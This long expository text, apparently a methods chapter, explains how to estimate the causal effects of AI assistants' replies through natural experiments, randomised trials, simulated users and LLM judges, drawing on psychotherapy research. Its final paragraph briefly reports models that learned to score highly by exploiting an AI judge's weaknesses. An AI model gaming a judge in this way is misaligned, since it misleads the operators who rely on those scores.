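Chen and colleagues compared replays only with new answers from the same model to the same question, because replays were more common for some models and questions than for others. Chance decided only whether a given answer was replayed or new. The crisis-line researchers compared counsellors within a shift for much the same reason. The estimate from the replays applies to questions that many people ask in identical words, such as what the capital of France is. The ten most common questions supplied 62% of the answers in the lottery,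 so people with unusual problems might react differently.

The second source of chance was congestion. People who wait longer for an answer have often asked a harder question, so Chen and colleagues used the same model's speed in answering *other* visitors that day as an instrument for the wait. They estimated that doubling the wait lowers the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.4 percentage points, from 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 2.7 points. Since congestion typically changed waits by only about 10%, the figure for a doubling is an extrapolation.

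Congestion is a weaker source of chance than a lottery because busy periods may bring different users. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, people wrote shorter messages during busy hours, and fewer of them were in the United States. Comparing only models that people were using in the same hour cut the estimated effect of waiting by about half. Congestion may also break the third assumption, because an overloaded server can slow the whole website, and on compar:IA the models wrote slightly less reasoning on congested days.

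### Chance in the model's own replies

A model that sometimes gives a hint and sometimes does not, in response to the same input, in effect assigns the hint at random. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, explain when software's decisions can serve as a natural experiment. For each case, they calculate the average probability of treatment (here, getting the hint) among cases with almost identical inputs. The data contain a fair comparison for cases of that kind only if that average is strictly between 0 and 1.

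During the pandemic, some American hospitals received relief money under a fixed eligibility rule. A simple regression suggested that each extra million dollars let a hospital treat 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. Comparing hospitals that narrowly qualified with those that narrowly missed out showed no increase.

For an assistant's replies, the assumption is again that the log contains everything the model received, which fails when the log is missing a stored note or another input. The estimate does not apply to students whom the model would always or never give a hint.

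Since conversation histories hardly ever repeat, the comparison is easier when the software reduces each conversation to a single score and acts on that.

### Rules with a threshold

Suppose a classifier scores each message for signs of distress, from 0 to 1, and the assistant shows a helpline number if the score reaches 0.80. Users whose messages score 0.79 and 0.81 should be nearly alike, but most of those at 0.81 see the helpline number and most of those at 0.79 do not. Comparing outcomes just above and just below a threshold is called *regression discontinuity*.

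The rule need not work perfectly. The model may offer the number unprompted to some users below the threshold, and some users above it may leave before it appears. The analyst then divides one jump by another, as with any instrument:

effect at the threshold = (jump in the outcome) / (jump in the share who see the number)

If 10% of users just below the threshold and 90% of those just above it see the helpline number, and the share who contact the helpline rises from 5% to 9%, the estimated effect of seeing the number is 4 percentage points divided by 0.8 (the difference in the share who see it), or 5 percentage points. Using a narrower band of scores makes the two groups more alike but leaves fewer users to compare.

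*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this method on 412 million Facebook comments. Software scored the comments for violence and incitement, hid those above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. Among people with no recent violations, those whose comment scored just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted over the next week. Having a comment deleted reduced that number by 0.12, or about half.

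Hiding a comment on Facebook had no detectable effect on later behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result from two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The trials covered 200,000 users in all, and hiding offensive content from those in the test groups did not change how they behaved. The Facebook result for deletion compares deleting a comment with hiding it, not with leaving it alone, because Facebook had already hidden the comments just below the deletion threshold.

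No published study appears to have applied regression discontinuity to an assistant's safety messages. Such a study would have to assume that nothing else changes at the threshold, which would be false if the same score also sent the conversation to a different model, as OpenAI's router does for some distressed users. It could also fail if users learned which words trigger the safety message and avoided them. Seeing the safety message may change what a person writes next, so the analyst should use only each user's first message that scores near the threshold, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with comments.

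The estimate would apply to users near the threshold. It could help an operator decide whether to lower the threshold slightly, but it could not show whether the message helps people in the most obvious danger.

### Updates and outages

When a company updates its assistant, users get the new version on a date they did not choose. An analyst can compare results before and after that date, assuming the results would otherwise have followed the same trend. The estimate applies to people who were using the service around that time, and it measures the combined effect of all the changes in the update.

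Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, used WildChat to study whether chatbots narrow the range of ideas that people bring to them. On their main measure, which covered moral, political and religious concepts, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new GPT version. They also followed the most active users individually, and all six measures pointed towards less diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. They call their evidence early-stage because something else may have changed around the same dates. For example, a new version might attract people who want it for a particular task.

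Changes in who takes part can mislead in the same way. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) tracked the daily mood and topics of posts in an online community for people with AI companions, before and after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. If upset users post more after an update, the average post becomes gloomier even if most users feel the same as before. OpenAI removed the older GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but restored it after users objected, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts. Users could then choose between models again, and those who went back to GPT-4o probably differed from those who did not.

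An update that reaches only some users is more informative, because the rest show what would have happened without it. In February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses that date to study whether ChatGPT replaces ordinary web searches, since households already using ChatGPT without an account could not choose when they gained access. A household that chooses when to start using ChatGPT may do so because its need for information has changed, which would affect its web searches anyway.

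Outages remove the assistant altogether. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US stock market hours to study small investors. It compares trading in each stock during an outage with trading at the same times on the previous five trading days. This assumes that outages do not coincide with unusual needs. The assumption would fail for an AI tutor that crashes under heavy demand the night before an exam, because students would be struggling more than usual that night even if the tutor were working.

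An outage shows the value of the whole assistant to people who would have used it at that moment, compared with whatever they do instead. If they switch to another assistant, the effect will look small. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 has a similar problem, since people could get round it with software that hides their location. *Beyond Code* (2025), which uses the ban to study software developers, reports that an earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on developers' output. Less experienced developers seemed to do better without ChatGPT.

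Most outages are also too short to show effects that build up slowly, such as loneliness. Researchers can create longer breaks from AI, as in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), which randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give it up for one day or two weeks.

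## Randomised experiments and the question each one answers

Natural experiments are limited to what a service leaves to chance. An operator who runs an experiment can choose what to randomise, and that choice determines which question the result answers. The operator might randomise the whole assistant, its opening message, a message at some later point, or one feature of its messages, such as warmth. Fresh and Shin define a separate estimand for each. They also define the effect of having one complete conversation instead of another, but nobody can assign a complete conversation directly.

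### Randomising the whole assistant

In an A/B test, chance decides which of two policies each user gets:

policy effect = average outcome if everyone used policy B − average outcome if everyone used policy A

The difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates this effect, which a company needs to know when it decides whether to release a new model. Fresh and Shin add that, besides random assignment, each policy must stay the same throughout the test, and one user's conversations must not change the assistant another user gets.

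A policy effect does not show which behaviour caused it. In Fresh and Shin's example, an instruction to be civil may also make a chatbot seem more expert and lead people to talk to it for longer. The same instruction may produce a long discussion with one person and a brief exchange with another, and the policy effect averages over both.

Analysts who want to know more often sort the conversations by what happened in them. Take the tutoring service that randomly assigned students to two versions of its model, where version B also gave hints to slightly stuck students. Sorting the students by whether they got a hint gives these success rates:

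| Students | Version A | Version B | Apparent advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a hint | 40% | 47% | +7 points |
| Got no hint | 73% | 85% | +12 points |
| All | 60% | 62% | +2 points |

Version B seems better by 7 points among students who got hints and by 12 points among the rest, yet it is only 2 points better overall. This happens because the slightly stuck students move from one group to the other. They get no hint under version A, which lowers the average of the students without hints, but they get one under version B, which raises the average of the students with hints. Only the bottom row compares the same kinds of students, because who got a hint depended on both the assistant and the student.

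Leaving people out causes the same problem. An analyst might drop the students in group B who never got a hint because they did not receive the treatment. The remaining students were all stuck to some degree and succeeded 47% of the time, so version B would look 13 points worse than version A.

An analyst can safely sort students by something that happened before the random assignment. For example, the analyst can compare the versions separately among students with low and high earlier marks, because random assignment divides each kind of student evenly between the versions.

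### Randomising the opening message

When the assistant speaks first, the user's messages can't affect its opening. A tutor might open with "What have you tried so far?" for a random half of students and with a short explanation of the method for the rest. Comparing the two groups' results measures the total effect of the choice of opening, including any effect through the students' replies and the tutor's reactions to them. That effect might differ if another model continued the conversation.

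Most users write to an assistant first, so its first reply depends on what they wrote. Fresh and Shin therefore treat that reply like any other message within a conversation. An operator can still randomise it, but the result is an average over all the first messages that users send.

The effect of an opening may also fade quickly. If a student replies "just tell me the answer", the conversation may soon be much the same whichever opening the assistant used.

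### Randomising a message at a given moment

To find out whether a hint helps a stuck student, an operator can use *turn-level randomisation*, in which software randomly chooses, at set points in a conversation, what kind of message the assistant sends next.

The method resembles the *micro-randomised trial*, which randomises each person repeatedly. *Sample size calculations for micro-randomized trials in mHealth* proposed this design for testing the near-term effects of health-app messages that help people make healthy decisions in the moment. In HeartSteps, an app that encouraged walking, researchers randomised up to five times a day whether the phone would suggest some activity, then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. The suggestions increased walking straight away, but the gains shrank over time, as Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Tailored Behavior-Change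 Messaging for Physical Activity*.

An operator who wants to run such a trial with an algebra tutor has to settle four things:

1. **The eligible moments.** The software might randomise whenever a student makes a second error on the same problem. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains that researchers exclude moments when a message would be unsafe or unethical, such as when the person is driving. The result then applies only to the eligible moments.
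2. **The options and their probabilities.** The tutor might give a hint or ask a question. The probabilities need not be equal, and HeartSteps sent a suggestion 60% of the time. They can also depend on the situation, as long as the software records them and every option has a real chance.
3. **The immediate outcome.** This should come soon enough for one message to affect it, such as whether the student gets the next step right.
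4. **The delayed outcome.** This is what the operator ultimately cares about, such as an exam mark.

Suppose the software gives hints more often to badly stuck students than to slightly stuck ones, with these results:

| Situation | Moments | Chance of a hint | Next step right after a hint | Next step right after a question | Effect of a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly stuck | 1,000 | 80% | 40% | 20% | +20 points |
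| Slightly stuck | 1,000 | 20% | 60% | 70% | −10 points |

Students get the next step right after 44% of hints and 60% of questions, so hints seem to do harm, even though the software chose every message at random. Most hints went to badly stuck students because the software gave those students a higher probability of getting one. Weighting each moment by the inverse of the probability of the message sent corrects this and gives 50% for hints and 45% for questions, an average effect of +5 percentage points. In an ordinary log the analyst has to estimate these probabilities, but here the operator set them.

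The average of +5 depends on how often each situation arises. If three-quarters of the moments involved slightly stuck students, the average effect would be −2.5 points, even though hints would work as before. Fresh and Shin therefore suggest also estimating the effect separately for different kinds of conversation. In this example, the separate estimates favour giving hints only to badly stuck students, which would lead to a correct next step 55% of the time, compared with 50% for giving hints every time.

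The trial also affects which situations arise. A hint at the first eligible moment may prevent a second such moment or make a later hint less useful. Statisticians therefore call the result a *causal excursion effect*, meaning the effect of briefly departing from the way the trial otherwise treats people. Each hint might help less if a tutor gave hints much more often than the trial did.

Delayed outcomes, such as exam marks, are harder to study by randomising each hint, because the number of hints a student receives still depends on how many eligible moments the student has. Suppose the software gives a hint at a random half of these moments. A struggling student with 20 such moments will get about ten hints, while a strong student with two will get about one. Hint counts will then correlate with low marks, even though each hint was given at random. To find out how hints affect exam marks,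 the operator should randomly assign students to tutors that give hints at different rates for the whole term.

### A field study of exercise messages

*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week study that used daily randomisation with messages from a language model. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part actively. Each day, participants answered questions about their mood and motivation and wrote a short reflection. The app then picked one of five systems, each with a 20% chance, to write a message encouraging exercise, and participants rated the message's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

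| What chose the type of message | What the participant received | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A fixed text | 2.62 |
| A learning algorithm | A fixed text | 2.76 |
| The language model | A text by the model | 3.79 |
| The language model, shown earlier messages and ratings | A text by the model | 3.89 |
| A learning algorithm | A text by the model | 3.79 |

The learning algorithm was a *bandit*, which increasingly favours the options that have received good ratings but still tries the others. All three systems that used the language model got much better ratings than the fixed texts, and their ratings did not differ significantly from one another. Each person was randomly assigned a system each day, so these comparisons are sound for the days that people rated.

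Comparisons between types of message are less reliable. Messages about the benefits of exercise had an average rating of 3.74, while those asking people to monitor their own activity averaged 3.22. But when the language model chose the type, it picked benefits 60% to 70% of the time, and people liked its messages more anyway. When Hofer and colleagues adjusted for which system was used, the gap fell from 0.52 to 0.23. The remaining gap could partly reflect when the model chose to mention benefits. Only the system in the first row chose the type at random, and its messages received 181 ratings, or about 45 for each of the four types.

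Song and colleagues also looked for lasting changes in motivation, but only some participants completed the questionnaires both before and after the study, and the changes were small and uncertain. Even if everyone had answered, the researchers could not have told which system was responsible, because each participant received a mixture of systems.

### Randomising one feature

An operator may want to know whether warmth helps, not just whether one particular warm message does. Fresh and Shin explain that randomly sending a warm or a neutral message isolates the effect of warmth only if the other differences between the messages don't affect the outcome or are unrelated to warmth.

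To separate the effects of warmth and length, an operator can write four versions of each message (warm and short, warm and long, neutral and short, neutral and long) and choose among them at random. Each user then contributes to the estimates for both features. The warm versions might still differ from the neutral ones in ways the operator didn't plan, such as being vaguer.

The same words can also express different things. Fresh and Shin imagine a chatbot that writes "I understand your concern about democratic institutions." This sounds sincere after a respectful exchange, but may sound sarcastic after several dismissive replies. Restricting the assistant to a small set of messages makes similar situations recur more often, so researchers can compare them. However, it also makes the conversation less natural, and the same message can still mean different things in different situations.

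### Comparing whole adaptive rules

An operator may want to compare plans such as "start with questions, and show a worked example if the student is still stuck after ten minutes". Researchers do this with a *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial* (SMART), which randomises people at a few decision points and can let later options depend on how they are doing.

Suppose 200 students are randomly assigned a tutor that starts with questions. After ten minutes, 100 are on track and carry on. The other 100 are stuck, and the software randomly gives half of them a worked example and the other half more questions.

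| After ten minutes | Next step | Students | Pass a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | More questions | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Stuck | Worked example | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Stuck | More questions | 50 | 15 (30%) |

The worked example raised the pass rate among stuck students by 20 points. Yet a simple comparison makes it look harmful, since 50% of students who saw it passed, compared with 63% of those who did not.

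To evaluate the whole plan, the analyst includes everyone whose treatment was consistent with it, the 100 students on track and the 50 stuck students who saw the worked example. Of these, 70% passed. But this group contains all the students on track and only half of the stuck ones, so each stuck student counts twice. The corrected pass rate is 65%, compared with 55% for the plan of asking questions throughout. A full trial would also include students whose tutor started with hints, and compare four plans.

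A micro-randomised trial usually studies what one message does in the short term, while a SMART compares sequences of decisions by a later result.

| Question | What to randomise | Main assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which assistant is better? | Which assistant each user gets | Each version stays the same, and users do not affect one another | Does not show which behaviour made the difference |
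| Which opening works better? | The first message | The same assistant continues the conversation in both groups | The effect may fade quickly |
| Does a hint help at this moment? | The message at eligible moments | The operator knows the probabilities, and every option can occur | Shows little about later outcomes or excluded moments |
| Does warmth itself help? | Versions that differ in warmth | Nothing else that matters goes along with warmth | Changing one feature alone is hard |
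| Which adaptive plan works best? | The next step at each decision point | The service will judge who is stuck as the trial did | Covers only the plans built into the trial |

### Do people compensate for what the experiment changes?

Stiles and colleagues argue that the responsiveness problem also affects experiments, because people may compensate for whatever the experiment changes. Their main evidence is research in which interviewers used four contrasting styles with mothers and got similar results.

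Experiments on psychiatric interviewing suggest that people only partly compensated for techniques the interviewer did not use. *Psychiatric Interviewing Techniques V. Experimental Study* (Cox, Rutter and Holbrook, 1981) found that mothers who could talk freely raised most of the key issues unprompted. But interviewers needed systematic questions to get good factual detail, and asking these questions did not make it harder to draw out feelings. A second experiment by the same researchers, reported in *Psychiatric Interviewing Techniques*, compared two styles that sought facts equally actively but differed in how actively the interviewer responded to feelings. The more active style drew out more emotion, and the difference was larger for mothers who expressed little unprompted, so technique mattered most when the mother did not compensate for its absence.

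Randomised trials of different psychotherapies raise the same issue. Stiles, Shapiro and Elliott point out in *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent?* that what therapists say differs between therapies. In one study, prominent therapists from three schools followed their schools' sharply different rules in 80% to 90% of what they said. Yet most reviews found little or no difference in how well clients did. Responsiveness could still explain the similar results, because random assignment does not stop therapists from adapting the assigned therapy to each client.

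Different therapies may also tie because they share the ingredients that matter, or because each suits different clients and the differences cancel out on average. Some of the ties may not be real. In three meta-analyses that Stiles, Shapiro and Elliott review, behavioural and cognitive therapies outperformed psychodynamic and humanistic ones by 0.44 to 0.53 standard deviations in direct comparisons. But researchers tend to get better results for the therapy they favour, and supporters of behavioural and cognitive therapies had run most of the comparisons.

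An experiment with an AI tutor could test more directly whether adapting helps. The operator would pair students at random and give one student in each pair hints in response to their own errors. The other student would get the same number of hints, timed to the first student's errors. If the two groups did equally well, the timing of the hints would not matter much.

A policy effect is still valid when the assistant compensates by changing another behaviour. Suppose an operator tells a tutor to ask fewer questions, and it explains more instead. If students do equally well, the A/B test has shown that the instruction makes no difference to their results, which is what the operator needs to know before adopting it. The test has not shown that questions are useless, because the extra explanation may have made up for the missing questions. To learn what questions contribute, the operator would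 have to stop the tutor from compensating, perhaps by fixing how much it explains.

Forcing a behaviour at random may also mean using it at a bad time. In the turn-level example, hints raised results by 5 points on average across both situations. A tutor that gave hints only to badly stuck students would raise results by 20 points when it gave them. The trial's average therefore understates how much hints help when a tutor uses them with judgement. Stiles and colleagues raise a similar concern about treatment manuals, which can lead therapists to use a technique without attending to the client's state, at least until they have mastered the method.

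One participant in the exercise study told Hofer and colleagues about writing a whole paragraph on some days, only for the app to ask how many minutes they had walked. The low ratings for fixed texts may reflect such mismatched replies as much as the advice in the texts.

An operator can measure the value of an AI assistant's judgement about when to give hints by having the model record whether it would give one, then having the software decide at random whether the user gets it. The operator can then estimate the effect of a hint separately for moments when the model would have given one and moments when it would not. The first estimate shows whether the assistant's current hints help, and the second shows whether it should give more.

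### How many users a trial needs

A common rule of thumb for comparing two success rates is:

users per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of size d at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² users per group, where p is the success rate without the change. Detecting a rise from 60% to 62% therefore takes about 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.02² = 9,600 users per group, or 19,200 in all. Detecting a rise of one percentage point would take four times as many.

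If only 29% of users give a rating, as on Crisis Text Line, each group has to grow to about 33,000 users, and the people who respond may still differ between the groups. Finding out which users a change helps requires even larger groups. Detecting a two-point difference in effect between two equal halves of the user base takes about four times as many people as detecting a two-point effect overall.

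A large AI company can recruit this many people in hours, but a school tutoring service may never have enough students. Randomising only the students who would receive the behaviour can reduce the number needed. In the tutoring example, version B's extra hints went to only a fifth of students, whose success rate rose from 50% to 60%. If the service could identify those students and randomise hints among them, it would need about 400 per group. It could find those 800 among roughly 4,000 students, whereas a trial that randomised all students would need 19,200.

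### Memory, learning and distressed users

Randomising the same person repeatedly works best when one message has little effect on the outcome of the next. A student who understood Monday's explanation will do better on Tuesday, whichever tutor they are randomly assigned that day. This *carry-over* can make a good tutor and a bad one look more alike than they are.

An assistant's memory can also carry effects from one version to another. Song and colleagues report that one system's instructions in the exercise study included up to ten days of the participant's previous messages and ratings, so it could build on what other systems had sent. Operators can give each version a separate memory or switch memory off, but they cannot make the student forget earlier conversations. If carry-over is likely to be large, it is safer to keep each student with one version for the whole trial.

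Assistants that learn during a trial can break Fresh and Shin's requirement that users not affect one another's assistants. In the exercise study, one copy of the bandit chose fixed texts for all participants, so one person's message could depend on other people's ratings. The average rating of 2.76 was also measured while the algorithm was still learning, and different early ratings might have led to another result.

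Freezing both versions throughout the trial avoids this. If the operator wants to test the learning itself, it can randomise whole schools and give each its own copy of the tutor. The number of schools then limits how precise the result can be, however many students each one has.

The main limit on experiments with distressed users is ethical. An operator should not randomly withhold a helpline number from someone in danger to find out whether the number helps. Excluding such moments protects people, but the trial then gives no evidence about the situations where a good reply matters most. Operators can still randomise between replies that experts consider equally acceptable, such as two ways of introducing the same helpline, and can stop the trial early if one group does worse.

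Distress can also come up unexpectedly. In the exercise study, someone wrote about the death of a close relative and got a generic reply. Even a trial of harmless-looking messages therefore needs a rule for taking people out of the randomisation.

### Why simulated users are not a substitute

Language models can simulate users, which seems to avoid the cost and ethical limits of experiments on real people. A researcher can describe the same person twice, have each copy talk to a different assistant, and compare the results. But *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the assistant can also change who the simulated person is.

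They call this *user drift*. In their example, the model plays a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may fill in the missing details by playing a serious athlete. If the coach speaks more generally, it may play someone less active. If the second man is more satisfied, the researcher cannot tell whether the coach was more helpful or the man was easier to please.

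In simplified notation, x is the kind of person, a is the assistant and Y is the outcome:

average outcome in a real trial = Σₓ P(x) × E[Y | a, x]

average outcome in a simulation = Σₓ P(x | a) × E[Y | a, x]

In a real trial, the mix of people, P(x), is the same for both assistants because people exist before they meet either one, but in a simulation it can depend on the assistant.

Suppose a language model plays the students in a simulated comparison of two tutors. Weak students solve a problem 40% of the time and strong ones 80%, whichever tutor they have. With a quiet tutor, the model plays weak and strong students equally often, so 60% succeed. With a tutor that gives many hints, it might play a weak student 70% of the time, because people who get a lot of help tend to be struggling in the text that language models learn from. Only 52% would then succeed, and the hints would appear harmful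 because the simulation had reproduced the confounding that the researcher wanted to avoid.

Lin and colleagues tested for drift with negative controls. They gave simulated users an age and a sex and had them discuss a book or film with an assistant that either praised or criticised it. In separate branches of the conversation, they asked about things the discussion could not change in a real person, such as race or whether the person had already heard of the book. They measured drift as

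½ × Σ |share giving an answer with one assistant − share giving it with the other|

This is the share of simulated users whose answers would have to change for the two groups to match. Because of random variation, it is rarely zero even without drift. The differences were substantial for most models tested, both in these conversations and in a simulated opinion survey.

Describing the simulated people in more detail often helped, but not always. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift in several models, while adding answers to questions closely related to the topic usually reduced it. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved little in the conversations. As the researchers added details, the estimated effect of the assistant shifted and then stabilised, though a stable estimate can still be biased.

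More capable models may not solve the problem, because drift comes from their ability to infer unstated facts from context. The evidence is mixed. The two smallest and oldest models drifted very little in the film conversations, but one of them, Gemma-3-4B, drifted especially far in the survey.

Lin and colleagues recommend treating simulated experiments as observational studies by default. Operators can still use simulated users to rehearse a trial, for instance to check that the software randomises at the right moments and that the assistant sends the randomly selected message.

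## Choosing the outcome and judging whether a reply fitted

Counting hints gives a well-timed hint the same weight as a badly timed one. Psychotherapy researchers often avoid this problem by rating whether the therapist did the right thing for the client, instead of counting how often the therapist did something. Kramer and Stiles call such ratings *evaluative measures* and think they may be the field's most common way of dealing with responsiveness. An AI company can similarly ask users, human reviewers or another language model whether a reply suited the moment.

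### Why ratings of fit predict outcomes

The best-known evaluative measure is the *alliance*, which covers how far client and therapist agree on the goals and tasks of therapy and how strong their bond is. Clients usually rate it by responding to statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other." Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues pooled 295 studies in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (2018) and found an average correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). Only 2% of the studies had a negative correlation. The alliance accounts for only about 8% of the variation in outcomes, but that is still more than most counts of techniques, which account for almost none.

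Stiles's explanation is that client and therapist achieve a good alliance by responding to each other appropriately, so a rating of the alliance already includes a judgement of fit. In the earlier example of six students, the second tutor gave three of them the right number of hints and the others too few. The number of hints correlates with the students' results at about 0.5, but a rating of how closely that number fitted each student's need would predict the results perfectly.

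Kramer and Stiles describe a study that fits this explanation. In three real cases of brief therapy, Silberschatz and colleagues classified each of the therapist's interpretations by whether it concerned the client's relationship with the therapist, and rated how well it suited that client's needs. In each case, suitability correlated with how productively the client worked, but the type of interpretation did not.

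Ratings of therapists' competence should also predict outcomes, because a competent therapist knows when to use a technique. Their average correlation with outcome was weaker than that of alliance ratings, at 0.17 in the ordinary analyses by Power and colleagues. Observers' ratings of the alliance correlate with outcome at 0.22, so the gap does not arise simply because clients rate the alliance while observers rate competence. But the confidence interval for competence reaches 0.26, so the true difference may be small.

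Evaluative measures do not specify what anyone did, a drawback that Kramer and Stiles themselves stress. A designer who learns that students do better when hints "fit" still does not know whether to give more hints, fewer hints or the same hints later. Raters can help by also recording the direction of the error, for example "two hints too few".

### Does a good alliance come before improvement?

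Getting better may lead clients to rate their therapist more warmly. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues found that alliance ratings correlate with outcome at 0.30 when taken at the end of therapy and at 0.22 when taken in the first five sessions. We would expect this difference if the later ratings partly reflect progress, although measurements taken close together tend to correlate more strongly anyway. In 66 studies that also adjusted for factors such as how ill clients were at the start, the average correlation fell only from 0.25 to 0.22.

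Another possibility is that some people get on well with everyone and also recover more easily. Zilcha-Mano (2017), in *Is the Alliance Really Therapeutic?*, separates this lasting tendency from changes in the alliance during therapy. Researchers can study the changes by comparing each patient only with themselves:

next session's symptoms = β₁ × this session's alliance + β₂ × this session's symptoms + error

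Each quantity is a deviation from the patient's own average, so a friendly personality or a severe illness that lasts throughout cannot produce the association. The second term accounts for improvement before the patient rated the alliance.

The largest analysis of this kind, *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020), combined 17 datasets covering the first seven sessions of 5,350 patients. The table compares its results with those of *The Relationship Between Working Alliance and Symptom Improvement in Cognitive Therapy* (Beierl, Murray and colleagues, 2021), which studied 230 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. A negative number means a better alliance goes with fewer symptoms.

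| Study and rater | Alliance and later symptoms | Symptoms and later alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, patients' ratings | −0.065 | −0.148 |
| Beierl and colleagues, therapists' ratings | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Beierl and colleagues, patients' ratings | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |

In the larger analysis, when patients rated the alliance one standard deviation above their own average, their symptoms at the next session were about 0.065 standard deviations below their own average. The influence of symptoms on alliance looks more than twice as strong, but it was measured over a shorter interval. Patients usually reported symptoms just before a session, rated the alliance about 50 minutes later, and reported symptoms again a week after that.

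Other results are mixed. All eight within-patient studies in Zilcha-Mano's review found that a better alliance preceded improvement for at least one kind of rater. One of the eight, *Therapist-Reported Alliance* (Zilcha-Mano, Solomonov and colleagues, 2015), found that earlier symptoms explained most of the link between therapists' ratings and outcome. Beierl and colleagues, by contrast, found links only for therapists' ratings. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a review, reports that the studies with the most frequent ratings found no influence of alliance on symptoms.

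Comparing patients with themselves does not remove confounders that change from week to week. A patient who finds a job on Tuesday may rate Wednesday's session highly and feel better a week later because of the job. Someone in a good mood may also rate everything highly. Rilveria (2026) followed 54 pairs of clients and therapists in *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?* and found that a person's alliance rating mainly predicted how that same person rated the quality of the next session.

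In *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015) tried to avoid these problems by using instrumental variables. They used a trial that had randomly assigned 308 people with early psychosis to cognitive behavioural therapy, supportive counselling or routine care alone. Patients' starting characteristics, such as years of education, helped predict how many sessions they attended and how good their alliances with their therapists were. The researchers used these differences, together with the random assignment, to estimate how the benefit of a session depends on the alliance.

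Each extra session lowered the symptom score 18 months later by 2.91 points with the best possible alliance and raised it by 7.74 points with the worst. The model assumes a straight line between these extremes, so extra sessions start to help at an alliance score of about 5 on the scale from 0 to 7.

The result supports a causal role for the alliance, but it depends on the strong assumption that education and the other characteristics change how much therapy helps only through attendance and alliance. This would be false if more educated patients learned more from the same session with an equally good alliance. The estimate for the worst alliance is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 14.45.

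### Language models as judges of fit

Companies cannot have people rate millions of conversations, so they increasingly use language models as judges. How a conversation turns out can influence a judge's ratings, just as feeling better can influence how a client rates a therapist. Suppose two students receive the same algebra hint at the same point. One replies "Oh, I see it now, thanks!" and the other "I still don't get it." A judge that reads both conversations to the end will probably rate the hint as better suited to the first student. Its ratings will then predict exam marks partly because they reflect which students understand algebra.

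For some purposes, a judge should score the outcome. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), a study of crisis counsellors, used a small open model, Gemma 2, to score how well conversations ended. The scores correlated at 0.47 with whether the texter stopped replying, and the model gave low scores to 94% of the conversations in which that happened. One of the researchers also read 50 pairs of conversations whose scores differed by at least two points, and in 47 pairs agreed with the scores about which conversation had ended better. This is good evidence that the model can identify a bad ending, but it does not show that the model can identify whether the counsellor's replies caused it, or how the texter felt the next day.

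An operator can take several precautions to get a judgement of fit:

1. **Hide what follows.** The judge should see the conversation only up to the reply it is rating. To find out how much hindsight matters, the operator can have it rate the same replies again with the rest of the conversation visible.
2. **Compare replies to the same history.** Even without the ending, a judge may give higher marks to replies in conversations with articulate students. Asking which of two replies better suits the same student at the same moment prevents this.
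3. **Ask what the user needs before showing the reply.** Otherwise, a persuasive reply may influence the judge's view of what the student needed.
4. **Look for known biases.** *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) describes instructions meant to stop a judge from favouring long replies, fluent wording, emotional language or text like its own.

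A turn-level experiment can show whether the judge is right, which none of these steps does. In the earlier trial, software randomly chose between a hint and a question. Hints worked better for badly stuck students (40% against 20%) and questions for slightly stuck ones (70% against 60%), and the two situations were equally common. The operator can have judges read the histories afterwards and say which message they would have sent, then compare outcomes when the random choice matched theirs with outcomes when it did not.

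| Judge's preference | Next step right when chance agreed | When chance disagreed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hint for badly stuck students, a question for the others | 55% | 40% | +15 points |
| Always a hint | 50% | 45% | +5 points |
| Always a question | 45% | 50% | −5 points |

The judge sees only what came before the random choice, so it cannot score the outcome by mistake. The difference measures how much users would gain if the assistant followed the judge's advice instead of doing the opposite. As before, the operator has to weight the results if the software was more likely to choose some messages than others.

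Published checks of judges mostly use weaker standards. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, compared a judge's scores with whether people in real debates said a reply had changed their view, and the scores distinguished effective replies well. For counselling, it could compare the judge only with experts' ratings, because the data did not include patients' later reactions. Agreement with experts is useful, but experts can be wrong about what will help.

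AI judges also vary in how well they agree with people. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the scores of the best judge tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings of a message's intention and 0.35 with ratings of its style. That comparison used 50 samples, and newer models may do better. The same study describes models that learned to score highly by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. An operator may therefore need to repeat a judge's experimental test after training an assistant to score well with it.

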